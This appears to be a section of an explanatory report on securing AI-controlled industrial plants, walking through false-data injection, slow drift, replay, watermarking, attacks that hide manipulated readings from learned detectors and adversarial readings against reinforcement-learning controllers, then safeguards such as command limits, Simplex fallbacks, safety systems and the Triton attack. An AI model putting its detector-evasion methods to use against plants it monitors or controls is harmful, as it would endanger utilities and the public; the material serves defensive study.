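It is less certain that the alarm would have prevented the explosion. A high-level alarm had been on since 3:09 that morning, and operators were used to it because they routinely overfilled the tower during startups. A separate high-level alarm had failed without anyone noticing. Supervisors knew the level sensor was faulty and had postponed the repair until after the startup. The crew might have ignored one more warning, especially as they expected the level to fall while the tower heated up. A check that stopped the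 inflow automatically would have depended less on the crew, but it would have needed to work in the unusual conditions of a startup.

Conventional automation might have helped even with the false reading. The procedure required operators to leave the outlet valve on automatic control with a setpoint of 50 per cent. The sensor never showed less than 78 per cent during the restart, so the controller would have opened the valve.

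## How can false readings pass the check?

A false reading passes the check if it agrees with everything the check compares it with. The reading from the faulty level sensor at Texas City did not, so a simple mass balance would have exposed it. An attacker can make false readings agree by changing several together, changing one slowly or replaying a recording. False readings can also agree by accident, when one cause affects several sensors or the physical model is wrong.

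### Readings that change together

In the earlier example, a pipe carrying 50 litres a second splits into branches of 30 and 20, with a meter on each branch and a third on the total. If only the meter on the larger branch is wrong and reads 35, the branch readings no longer add up to the total. But if the total meter falsely reads 55 as well, the readings pass the check, because 35 + 20 = 55 and every residual is zero.

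Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, prove that this works for any set of meters whose readings are sums of the unknown quantities, each multiplied by a fixed number. They first published the result in 2009. Their model is:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the list of unknowns, and e is the noise. H is a table that shows how each reading depends on the unknowns. For the pipe, x contains the two branch flows, and H has one row per meter: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

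The attacker picks the errors to put into the estimates, c, and adds Hc to the readings. The least-squares estimate, x̂, then moves by exactly c, so the change cancels out:

new residual = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = old residual

To raise the first branch by 5, the attacker sets c = (5, 0). Hc is then (5, 0, 5), which gives the readings 35, 20 and 55.

| Case | First branch | Second branch | Total | Size of largest residual |
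|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flows | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| One false reading | 35 | 20 | 50 | 1.67 |
| First branch and total false | 35 | 20 | 55 | 0 |
| Both branches false | 35 | 15 | 50 | 0 |

A tighter alarm limit would not help, because the residuals are the same as they would have been without the attack.

#### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to know H. Anyone could work it out for the pipe, but for a power grid H depends on which lines are in service and on their electrical properties. Liu and colleagues point out that grid operators often change the layout, for maintenance and after faults, and that normally only the control centre has the current version.

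Smaller processes may be easier for an attacker to learn. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulates an attacker who works out a model of a fluoride-dosing process from its signals. The attacker then alters the commands and readings together, which moves the process to a new target without detection.

The attacker also has to change the right readings, either at the meters or on their way to the control centre. With m meters and n unknowns, controlling any m − n + 1 meters is enough. For the pipe, that is any 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 of the three meters.

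In a standard test grid with 300 buses (the points where lines meet) and 1,122 meters, the same formula gives more than 800 meters. But an attacker who can choose the meters needs far fewer, because each reading depends on only a few unknowns. In most of the simulations by Liu and colleagues, 10 meters were enough to put a chosen error into one estimate.

Those simulations used a simplified grid model that becomes less accurate for large grids, and experienced operators might notice that something was wrong. But *Graphical Methods for Defense Against False-data Injection Attacks* (Bi and Zhang, 2013) cites an experiment in which such an attack shifted an estimate in modern grid software by more than 50 per cent without triggering an alarm.

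#### Protecting a few meters

The attack fails if the attacker cannot change enough of the readings. Bi and Zhang explain that preventing the attack requires protecting a set of meters that could determine all the unknowns without the others, and that protecting such a set is sufficient. The smallest such set has as many meters as there are unknowns.

In the pipe example, the owner has to protect two of the three meters. If the meters on the first branch and the total are secure and read 30 and 50, any reading other than 20 on the second branch fails the check. If only the total is secure, an attacker can make the branches read 35 and 15, which still add up to 50. An owner who only needs to know the first branch's flow can protect that meter alone.

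Protecting a meter might require guards, cameras or tamper-proof communication, so the cost rises with every meter. Bi and Zhang estimate that a large grid has up to several hundred unknowns. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) concludes that fully protecting a grid with several thousand buses would probably exceed any practical security budget.

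Owners of large grids therefore have to choose which estimates matter most. Bi and Zhang developed a method for finding a small set of meters to secure in order to protect any chosen group of estimates. On the 300-bus grid, it finds a nearly optimal answer in seconds, while an exact calculation may take days. It can also plan the order of work, which is useful because a long upgrade in random order could leave many estimates open to attack until late in the project.

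### Errors that grow slowly

An attacker who controls only one reading can change it gradually. In the example tank, the water rises by 3 centimetres a minute, and the check predicts each reading by adding 3 to the last one. Suppose the attacker makes the reported level rise by only 1.5. Every residual is then 1.5 centimetres in size, the same as the CUSUM's allowance for noise, so the running total never leaves zero:

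new S = max(0, 0 + 1.5 − 1.5) = 0

After an hour, the water has risen by 180 centimetres but the reading has risen by only 90. The check misses the difference because each prediction starts from the previous false reading. The same CUSUM caught a cruder fault, a frozen sensor, after 21 centimetres.

A separate rule could flag readings that rise by exactly 1.5 centimetres every minute, because they contain no noise. The attacker can add noise, but this makes the residuals larger on average, so the error has to grow more slowly to pass the check.

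An observer with a gain of ½ also limits the attacker, because its residual settles at twice the error the attacker adds each minute. With the same CUSUM, the attacker could add only 0.75 centimetres a minute, or 45 an hour, but the observer would raise more false alarms.

A test that examines each moment separately is more likely to miss attacks that develop in stages. In *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, a common statistical method of this kind flagged only 53 per cent of the attack time at the SWaT testbed for this reason.

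The reported tank level can also be too high. The outlet pump may then keep running until the tank is empty, which can burn out the pump, as *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes.

#### What a longer balance can catch

An hourly balance would expose the 90-centimetre error, because the flow meters imply a rise of 180.

But a 1 per cent error in the inflow meter changes that prediction by 7.2 centimetres, and the same error in the outflow meter changes it by 5.4. If one meter reads high and the other reads low, the prediction is off by about 13 centimetres. The alarm limit has to allow for this, so an attacker can hide a change of about 13 centimetres an hour.

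If each balance starts from the latest reading, the hidden error reaches about a metre in eight hours. A daily balance would not solve the problem, because the uncertainty from the flow meters grows at the same rate. Meters with half the error would halve the amount an attacker could hide, but they cost more and need regular calibration.

The attacker could also falsify the inflow. If that meter shows 0.0175 cubic metres a second instead of 0.020, a rise of 1.5 centimetres a minute matches what the balance predicts. The plant then needs evidence other than the falsified readings. For example, an employee could measure the depth by hand once a shift, which would limit the error to what can build up between measurements.

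### Replay and watermarking

An attacker can replay recorded readings, as Stuxnet did at Natanz, to supply a consistent set without knowing the plant's equations. *Secure control against replay attacks* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2009) considers a plant in steady operation. The old readings fit the current commands because little has changed, so the residuals look normal.

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy, now called watermarking, is a form of active monitoring. It adds small random changes to the commands, and a recording of earlier sensor readings won't show the effects of those changes.

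Suppose the controller of the example tank randomly sets the inlet flow 5 per cent above or below normal every minute. Each change raises or lowers the level by an extra 0.6 centimetres. The noise in the residual has a standard deviation of 1.4 centimetres, so one minute of readings is not enough to tell whether they are genuine.

The check therefore multiplies each residual by the expected effect of that minute's change, +0.6 or −0.6, and averages the results. In normal operation, the prediction includes the change, so the average stays near zero. During a replay, the readings lack the predicted effect, so the average moves towards −0.36. After about 50 minutes, a shift of that size is three standard deviations from zero. If the changes are 10 per cent instead of 5, the shift reaches three standard deviations after about 13 minutes.

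Faster detection reduces control quality. Mo and Sinopoli describe the loss as less accurate control or more control effort. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) explains that designers can set a maximum loss of performance and then choose the watermark that gives the best chance of detection within that limit. A storage tank can tolerate a varying inflow, although its valve would move up to 1,440 times a day and wear faster. Random changes of 10 per cent in a chemical dose would be harder to accept, and a pump that can only be on or off cannot make small changes.

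An adaptive watermark can disturb the system less. *DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to keep the random changes small in normal operation and strengthen them when a replay seems likely. In a test on a physical stepper motor of the kind found in machine tools, detection confidence reached its maximum within five samples of the start of a replay.

The researchers also compared their method with fixed watermarks in a simulation of the motor. They designed the fixed watermarks with a single linear model, although the motor behaves differently at different speeds. Some disturbed the motor too much, and others were too weak to reveal the replay reliably. DynaMark avoids this trade-off, but engineers have to build a simulator from normal data and tune the method for each process.

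Watermarking has been studied mostly by control theorists, whose results can be hard to check. Zacchia Lun, D'Innocenzo and colleagues (2019) reviewed 138 studies of attacks and defences in control systems in *State of the art of cyber-physical systems security*, and found none that supplied a package for repeating its tests. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) extends watermarking to controllers that act on camera images.

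Watermarking does little against the other attacks described above. If an attacker adds a slowly growing error to live readings, the readings still show the response to the random changes.

### Faults without an attacker

A fault shared by most of the duplicate sensors can make a voting check reject the correct reading. If dirt makes two of three level sensors read 240 and 241 centimetres while the third correctly reads 200, the median is 240 and the check rejects the 200.

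State estimation has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues note that when bad readings are related, a good reading can have the largest scaled residual. Suppose the pipe's first branch has a second meter, and a technician has calibrated both first-branch meters against the same faulty instrument. Both show 35 instead of 30, while the second branch and the total correctly show 20 and 50.

The best estimates for the branches are then 34 and 18. The residuals, divided by their expected standard deviations, are about 2.6 for each wrong meter and 6.3 for each correct one. The software therefore removes a correct meter. The remaining readings agree exactly, so it accepts the false 35.

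Some methods test groups of suspect readings together. Even these can miss an error shared by two meters if they choose the explanation with the fewest faulty meters, because a fault in one meter could explain the readings equally well. Using different types of meter, and calibrating them at different times with different instruments, makes a shared error less likely. The plant then has to stock more kinds of spare parts and train its staff on each type.

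The physical model can also be wrong. Suppose the check on the example tank relies on commands instead of flow meters. On a freezing night, the PLC closes the inlet and stops the pump, so the model predicts a constant level. But ice has jammed the inlet valve open and frozen the level sensor. The reading stays constant, as predicted, while the water rises 12 centimetres a minute. A working flow meter on the inlet would reveal the fault.

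Power grids have a similar problem when the grid model has the wrong layout, for example when it treats a disconnected line as connected. Liu and colleagues cite work from 1989 showing that tests based on residuals can miss such errors.

Some parts of a plant have too few sensors for any model to check. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes an audit in which rules learned from normal data flagged only 13 to 16 of SWaT's 36 attacks. The rules missed attacks on stages without meters and changes smaller than normal noise. The GeCo detector caught 86 per cent of the attacks in the same recording, so better equations can catch some of what these rules missed, but they still need a measurement to be compared with.

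### How attackers hide from learned detectors

An attacker can deceive a neural network that checks a plant's readings without knowing the plant's equations. Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) tested this on an autoencoder in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*. An autoencoder compresses all the readings into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. It learns from normal operation, so a poor reconstruction suggests that something is wrong.

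One study tested three ways to hide an attack. The first replayed old readings. The second, which required full knowledge of the detector, adjusted the false readings step by step until the reconstruction error fell. The third needed no access to the detector. It used a second neural network, trained on the plant's normal data, to make suspicious readings look normal.

The table gives the detector's recall, the share of attack moments it flagged. The simulated town network is a new version of the one in BATADAL.

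| Method of hiding | Readings the attacker can change | Simulated town network | WADI testbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Replay | All | 0 | 0.07 |
| Step-by-step adjustment | All | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Second neural network | All | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Replay | Those from one PLC | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Step-by-step adjustment | Those from one PLC | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Second neural network | Those from one PLC | 0.34 | 0.36 |

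Replay was very effective when the attacker controlled every reading, but less reliable when they controlled only some. In another test on the simulated network, partial replays raised more alarms than no concealment until the attacker controlled about 40 of the 43 signals, because the old readings conflicted with the live ones. The step-by-step method avoided this problem, and at WADI it needed only 4 of 82 sensors to cut the detector's recall from 0.68 to 0.12.

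The second neural network needed about 5 milliseconds to produce each set of false readings, so it could keep up with a live plant. It also worked against two other types of neural network. In a live trial at WADI, the detector caught four of five manipulations when the researchers didn't hide them and none when they did. For this trial, the researchers assumed that the attacker could change every reading.

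Other researchers have had similar results at SWaT. They hid real attacks from a different neural network by changing the readings of an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors, according to *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026).

A detector can catch most random errors and still miss the changes that affect an AI most. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) examines a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Separate models used the readings to judge the condition of equipment such as the cooler and the pump. The detector flagged 82.8 per cent of random errors in single channels.

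The researchers then considered attackers who control one to four channels. In 64.7 per cent of the combinations of channels and equipment they examined, a small coordinated change could shift the model's judgement with almost no effect on the detector. These models, which are learned from data, have the same weakness that Liu and colleagues found in power grids.

Not every such weakness allows a successful attack, because a change large enough to matter may still set off the alarm. When the researchers tried actual attacks on 680 test cases, they found 94 in which the model reported the equipment as healthier than it was and no alarm sounded. Such an error could lead an AI to keep running a cooler that needs repair.

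#### Equations written by a language model

It is harder to get false readings past a check based on physical equations than past one based on a general impression of what is normal, but engineers need time to write the equations. *PIA* (Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour, 2026) used a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to write them instead. Given a description of the BATADAL water network, the model proposed equations, such as one linking a pump's flow to the rise in pressure across it, then tested them on normal data and revised them. The finished detector contains about 20 equations and runs without the language model.

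PIA reached an F1 score of 0.88 on the test attacks, without point adjustment, while the best of six other detectors reached 0.50. PIA's advantage was largest on four attacks that used false readings to hide their effects. Its alarm was on for 82 to 99 per cent of each of these attacks, while no other detector's alarm was on for more than 36 per cent of any of them. In one case, the attacker replayed a pumping station's readings, but they no longer matched the live pressure at a neighbouring station.

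An average design session took only a little over three minutes. Testing on real data was essential because equations that the model wrote from the description alone lowered the F1 score by 0.28.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The six other detectors did not include GeCo, which caught all 14 BATADAL attacks in an earlier study. The attacks also come from a fixed recording, so nobody designed them to fit PIA's equations. An attacker who knew the equations would have to falsify more readings, but could still try to make them all agree.

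Erba and colleagues point out that authenticating every sensor signal would eventually prevent their attacks on the data sent from the plant, but would hinder normal operation. Authentication would not reveal that the sensor itself was wrong.

### Sensors with a separate path

In one attack in the BATADAL recording, the attacker changed a tank's level reading on its way to a controller, while the level reported to the monitoring system stayed within its normal range. Neither PIA nor any other detector in the comparison flagged more than about a quarter of the attack.

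A separately wired sensor can expose such a change if the plant compares the sensor's signal with the value that the controller or AI uses. Suppose the example tank has a second level sensor with its own cable to a small device not on the network. If both sensors are equally noisy, the three-sigma limit for the difference between them is again 4.2 centimetres.

An error that grows by 1.5 centimetres a minute would exceed this limit in the third minute. More importantly, the hidden error cannot build up from hour to hour, as it can with a flow balance, because the device compares two levels directly. A replay would also exceed the limit once the real level had moved a few centimetres from the recorded one. Neither test needs a physical model or a watermark.

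The theory also supports adding independent measurements. Chebolu and colleagues prove that adding an independent check never makes small coordinated changes harder to detect. In a simpler example with five sources of crop data, 6 of the 31 possible combinations of sources gave an attacker a harmful blind spot. Adding a direct check on fertiliser use reduced the six to two, and adding another on the planted area removed those two.

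The separate path has to cover the response as well as the measurement. If the device sends its alarm only through SCADA, an intruder in SCADA could suppress it. The device could instead use its own wiring to sound a local siren or close the inlet, although closing the inlet on a false alarm would interrupt the supply.

An attacker can still tamper with a sensor that has separate wiring. In one of the electromagnetic attacks that Ahmed and Zhou describe, the sensor's wire acted as an antenna. The attacker would have to get close to the equipment and change both sensors' readings by the same amount to pass the check. Using a different type of sensor as the second one makes matching the two changes harder and also protects against some shared faults.

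Nobody seems to have published a test of separately wired sensors in a working plant, so how much they help is uncertain. The cost is easier to predict. One more sensor and a short cable are affordable for a tank beside the control room, but hundreds of sensors and cables are not. A remote site also needs a way to call for help if nobody is there to hear the siren.

Owners therefore need to decide which readings to protect first. In tests on the hydraulic rig, Chebolu and colleagues ranked groups of channels by how much an attacker could change a model's judgement without affecting the detector. The first ten checks in that order found a median of four successful hidden attacks, while ten checks in random order found none. A waterworks could use a similar ranking to choose where to install its first few separate cables.

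## Is an AI controller safe behind both measures?

An AI controller is safer with an air gap and a sensor check, but it can still cause damage. The air gap limits who can reach the plant, and the sensor check tests whether the readings are plausible. Neither tests whether the AI's decisions are good, so the plant also needs safeguards between the AI and the equipment.

### What changes when an AI reads the sensors

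Engineers can work out in advance how a fixed rule will respond to a false reading. If a PLC closes a tank's inlet at 3 metres and the level sensor reads 5 centimetres too low, the inlet closes at 3.05 metres.

A learned controller may combine dozens of readings, and small errors in many of them can add up. Suppose an AI sets a tank's target level from a weighted sum of 100 readings, and a 1 per cent error in any one moves the target by 1 centimetre. If random faults shift every reading by 1 per cent, some up and some down, most of the errors cancel and the target typically moves by about √100 = 10 centimetres. An attacker who chooses the direction of each error can move it by 100 centimetres. Any controller with so many inputs has this weakness. In a neural network, the effect of each reading also depends on the others, which makes the worst case harder to calculate.

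*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) compared one conventional and two learned controllers on simulated power grids. The conventional controller calculated its actions from an approximate model of the grid. The learned controllers used the reinforcement learning methods PPO and A2C. The researchers changed the readings by up to 5 per cent, first at random and then in directions chosen to distort the controller's actions. The table gives the average scores on a 39-bus grid. Lost energy, overloaded lines and voltages outside the limits all lower the score, so a value closer to zero is better.

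| Controller | True readings | Random errors | Chosen errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| Learned (PPO) | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| Learned (A2C) | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

The scores varied widely between test cases, but errors chosen by the simulated attacker hurt the learned controllers far more than the conventional one. The attacker needed to know only how the controllers responded to trial readings, not how they worked internally. On a smaller grid, false readings made the PPO controller charge a battery at peak demand and overload a power line for more than eight hours in a day.

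A newer paper, Chung and Zhang's *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026), reports a similar weakness and a partial remedy. The researchers trained an AI to regulate voltage on a simulated 123-bus network with 20 solar installations. Over 50 simulated days, voltages went outside their limits 650 times with true readings and 5,437 times with false ones. They then trained a new version with false readings included, and the same attack caused no violations. A version trained on a weaker attack still had 257 violations.

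The false voltages in that experiment could differ from the true ones by up to 0.1, on a scale where 1 is normal and the permitted range is 0.95 to 1.05. A good sensor check might catch errors that large, but the experiment did not include one.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) reports more reassuring results on a simulated 14-bus grid. When false readings differed from the true ones by at most 10 per cent, the AI kept more than 90 per cent of its normal performance and changed fewer than two actions per 1,000 steps. A second attacker, which learned when and how to interfere, cut performance below 30 per cent. It could make small changes, but it could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, which a simple range check would catch. The published results don't separate the damage caused by each kind of change, so a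 range check might have prevented much of it.

Building controllers can also be vulnerable. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) tested attacks on an AI that controlled a building's battery in a simulation using recorded energy data. The most damaging attack more than tripled electricity consumption, but its changes to the readings were obvious. Subtler attacks did less harm, though it was still significant.

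All of these experiments used simulations. Nobody seems to have published a similar attack on a learned controller for a water system, so it is uncertain how well the results apply there.

### Why plausible readings can still mislead the AI

A sensor check tests whether the plant could be in the condition the readings describe, but not how the AI would respond to that condition.

In the example with 100 readings, suppose each sensor's normal noise has a standard deviation of 1 per cent. An attacker who replaces this noise with chosen errors of 1 per cent produces a chi-squared score of 100, which is exactly the average score in normal operation, but the AI's target still moves by a metre. A CUSUM with separate totals for positive and negative residuals would detect the errors if they kept the same direction for long. Detection may come soon enough for a tank, but not for a grid where one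 wrong switching action can overload a line.

Physical equations reduce an attacker's options. In the earlier pipe example, the three meters measure only two independent flows, so an attacker can choose two readings freely but the third must match them. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) explains that such constraints make attacks borrowed directly from image recognition work poorly on power systems. Researchers have still designed attacks that satisfy the constraints and pass the grid's tests for bad data. More independent meters leave an attacker less freedom, but the attacker can use whatever remains to find the plausible condition to which the AI responds worst.

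The design of the check matters too. Broda-Milian and colleagues found false readings that were statistically hard to tell from real ones when the order of the readings was ignored, but the attack was detectable from the changes between consecutive readings. A plant could therefore test those changes as well as the values.

Owners can also make the AI less sensitive to false readings. In the battery experiment, limiting the AI to a fixed list of charging rates reduced the effect of the attack by about three-quarters. Training the AI on false readings also helps, as the voltage experiment showed, but nobody can include every future attack in the training data.

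### Bad decisions on true readings

An AI may also make a bad decision when every reading is correct. One cause is training data that shows only one way of running the plant.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in an AI trained to run the water chillers that cool two commercial sites. The existing rule-based controller had kept many settings the same throughout the records, so the AI's model could predict energy use accurately without using those settings. That made it useless for choosing between them. The researchers found the problem, which an ordinary accuracy test would have missed, by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. A model trained on records from a waterworks that has always used the same target level would have the same problem.

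Plants also change after the controller is trained. The chillers gradually lost efficiency as dirt and scale built up, then recovered as soon as someone cleaned them. Temperature sensors drifted for months and jumped when technicians recalibrated them. Both kinds of change can produce true readings unlike any in the training data.

Sometimes the sensors don't measure what matters most. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) describes AI control of chlorine in a simulated water network where contamination occasionally enters the pipes. No sensor shows when or where this happens, so the AI must infer it from indirect signs. If those signs resemble an ordinary change in demand, the AI could choose the wrong dose even though every sensor works.

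A model that performs well on average can still fail in rare cases. In *FLARE*, Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026) tested five small language models on restoring power after simulated faults. In at least half of its attempts, each model matched the best plan they had found. In the worst 5 per cent of attempts, the models avoided less than a fifth of the outage cost that the best plan would have avoided.

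AI controllers can sometimes cope with unfamiliar conditions. *How Accurate Do Building Simulations Need to Be for AI-Based HVAC Control?* (2025), from Columbia University's Building Energy Research Laboratory, reports that AI controllers regulated temperature effectively even after training on simulations with the wrong thermal properties. The AI that Luo and colleagues tested learned to correct for some miscalibrated sensors and exceeded its limits on temperatures and flows about as often as the rule-based controller.

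Power grids may be harder to control. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini et al., 2025) tested popular reinforcement learning methods on tasks designed with grid operators, and the results highlighted the need for new algorithms. Controllers that do not learn also fail. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes one that simulates the effects of its options before acting, and it failed to complete 19 of 208 new scenarios. An owner should therefore compare the AI with the controller it would replace, including in rare conditions. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that safety-related edge cases are hard to capture in industrial data, so a comparison based on old records alone may miss them.

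### How far do the two measures back each other up?

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts to mislead an AI through false readings. Isolation stops 90, and the sensor check catches 80 per cent of the rest:

100 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 successful attempts

These percentages are invented because nobody has measured either one at working plants. The calculation also assumes that an attacker who gets past the isolation is no better than average at deceiving the check.

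That assumption is doubtful. Isolation mostly stops attackers with little skill or patience, so those who remain are likely to be more capable. Stuxnet's developers managed both to get malware into an isolated plant and to replay convincing readings. If a share s of the attackers who get in can always defeat the check, and it catches 80 per cent of the others, the number of successful attempts is:

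10 × (s + 0.2 × (1 − s)) = 2 + 8s

| Share who can defeat the check | Successful attempts out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A quarter | 4 |
| Half | 6 |
| 95 per cent | 9.6 |

Sensor cross-validation adds almost no protection against attackers because nearly all of them can defeat it. An owner can lower this share (s) by running the check outside SCADA, on a separate device with its own sensor wiring, so that an attacker also has to tamper with equipment on site.

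The calculation does not cover accidents. Air-gapping does not prevent sensor faults, so if cross-validation caught 80 of 100 faults, 20 would go undetected. Neither measure stops the AI from making bad decisions based on accurate readings.

| What goes wrong | What both measures leave uncovered | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder sends commands | Attacks by insiders or by anyone who crosses the gap | Command limits and a separate safety system |
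| An intruder falsifies readings | False values that fit the physical model | Independent sensors, command limits and a separate safety system |
| A sensor fails by itself | Errors that are small, slow or shared by several sensors | Different types of sensor, regular calibration and a separate safety system |
| The AI errs on true readings | All such errors | Command limits, a fallback controller, a separate safety system and human approval |

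### Limits on commands

The simplest extra safeguard is to reject commands outside a permitted range. It works the same way whether a bad command comes from a false reading, a poisoned model or an ordinary error. The limits should be enforced by a PLC or another device that the AI cannot reprogram.

A fixed range suits a tank, but in a power grid the safety of a switching action depends on the state of the rest of the network. In Subrahmanyam and Choudhary's experiment, a program called a guard therefore calculated the effect of connecting two parts of the grid before allowing the connection. No unsafe action reached the simulated grid. The guard rejected 15,706 actions proposed by the language models, and 96.4 per cent of these would have broken a physical limit, most often by overloading equipment. The other 564 rejections were unnecessary, and each one wasted time during an outage.

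The guard used the true state of the simulated grid, while the language models received incomplete and sometimes false reports. A guard at a real plant would depend on sensors, so it could make the same mistakes as the AI. The models tested were also far smaller than the strongest ones available in 2026, and those stronger models might propose fewer unsafe actions.

Limits can also remove much of the benefit of using AI. After the waterworks in the earlier example installs its larger pump, it needs a target of at least 3.0 metres to keep enough water for firefighting. With an upper limit of 3.2 metres, the AI can choose only within a 20-centimetre range. In larger systems, limits can conflict. Luo and colleagues had 59 limits on the AI's commands and another 24 on the resulting conditions. Some combinations left no permitted command, so engineers had to work out which limits were necessary.

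### Handing over before it is too late

A command can be within its limits and still be wrong for the plant's current state. The Simplex arrangement, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, addresses this with a separate monitor that tracks that state. The AI normally controls the equipment, but if the plant is heading toward an accident, the monitor switches to a simple fallback controller while that controller still has time to prevent it.

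The switching point depends on how fast the process can move. Suppose the small example tank is 4 metres deep. With the inlet open and the outlet pump off, the water rises by 12 centimetres a minute. The monitor checks the level once a minute, the inlet valve takes two minutes to close, and the sensor may be wrong by 4 centimetres:

handover level = 400 − 12 × (1 + 2) − 4 = 360 centimetres

If the level reaches 3.6 metres, the fallback controller closes the inlet, and the tank will not overflow even in the worst case. The AI can be as complicated as the owner likes, because engineers only have to prove that the monitor and the fallback controller work.

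That proof holds only if the sensor is accurate. If an attacker has slowly shifted the sensor until it reads a metre low, the monitor will not read 3.6 metres until the true level is 4.6, and the tank overflows before then. The monitor therefore needs its own level sensor. Engineers also have to calculate a lower handover level, because a fallback that only closes the inlet would let the pump empty the tank.

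Finding the switching point is much harder for a power grid, which can have thousands of possible layouts. A fallback plan that works in one layout may overload a line in another. An owner who cannot calculate the switching point precisely has to switch to the fallback early, which gives the AI less time in control.

As a related safeguard, the cooling AI from the two-site trial hands control back to the existing rules when it finds no safe action (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). But the AI's own predictions help determine what counts as safe, so if they are wrong, it may keep control when it should give it up. A Simplex monitor avoids this by making the decision independently.

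### Safety instrumented systems and the Triton attack

A safety instrumented system shuts equipment down when a process crosses fixed limits. Its sensors, logic and valves or switches are separate from the normal controls. In the small tank, a float switch at 3.8 metres could cut the power to a spring-loaded valve, which would then close within seconds whatever the AI or the PLC commanded.

The international standard IEC 61508 defines four levels of reliability for safety systems. At the second level, a system that rarely has to act may fail between one in 1,000 and one in 100 of the times the plant needs it. That figure doesn't apply to a deliberate attack, because an attacker who can rewrite the system's program can make it fail every time.

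In the 2017 Triton attack, hackers gained remote access to a computer that engineers used to program the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. They installed malware that could rewrite the controllers' programs. The controllers had a physical switch to block such changes, but staff had left it set to allow them.

In August 2017, some of the controllers detected a fault in their own programs and shut the process down, and the owner investigated and found the malware. The security company FireEye, which described the attack that December, thought the attackers had probably caused the shutdown by accident while developing a way to do physical damage. With the safety system disabled, a second attack through the normal controls could have caused an explosion or released toxic gas. In 2022, US prosecutors published charges against an employee of a Russian defence research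 institute.

An AI controller should therefore have no connection that could change the safety system. A plant can let the safety system send readings out through a data diode and keep the programming computer disconnected except during maintenance. For a simple hazard such as an overflowing tank, a float switch wired directly to a valve is even better because it has no program to attack, although someone on site could disable it.

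A safety instrumented system also protects only against the dangers for which engineers have set limits. A float switch prevents an overflow but not a chlorine overdose. Shutting down can be harmful too, since a town may need water from the tank that the system has just cut off.

### Human approval

Human approval works best when decisions are slow and the operator has evidence the AI lacks. For example, before accepting a lower tank level, an operator could phone a colleague at the tank or check a separate gauge.

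An AI that proposes new settings every five minutes would also produce 288 approval requests a day, close to the 300 alarms a day that the guidelines mentioned earlier treat as the most one operator can manage. A plant could require approval only for unusual changes, such as moving the tank's target level by more than 20 centimetres in a day. An attacker could then make smaller changes without approval, so the automatic limits would still be necessary.

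Approval also involves operators in decisions, which keeps them in practice for emergencies, according to CISA and ASD's ACSC. Operators lose this benefit if they approve every request without thinking.

### Google's cloud-controlled cooling

Google combined several of these safeguards without an air gap. In 2016, it introduced an AI that recommended cooling settings for its data centres. Operators found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, so by 2018 Google had let the AI change the settings itself (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

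Every five minutes, the AI in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions it had low confidence in or that broke the operators' limits. It then sent the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against its own limits before carrying it out. If the AI broke a safety limit, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could return to the conventional rules at any time.

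With the local check, an intruder who took over the cloud AI could only have sent commands within the local limits, provided those limits were secure. Such commands could still have wasted energy or worn out equipment. Google deliberately kept the AI to a narrow range of operating conditions and accepted smaller savings as a result. Even so, Gamble and Gao reported that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent after nine months. They described the system as safe and dependable, but published no tests of how it would respond to an attack.

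Less is known about what happened next. In 2022, Luo and colleagues reported live tests of a similar algorithm at a university campus and a mixed-use building. It cut energy use by about 9 and 13 per cent, respectively, over three months at each site. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that these were two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. The survey also does not count Google's data-centre system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. However, Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, describe their reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres.

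Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) still calls Google's 2016 cut of up to 40 per cent in cooling energy the industry's best-known benchmark. It warns that such figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what other operators can save. Google does not seem to have said publicly whether the 2018 system still runs in the same form.

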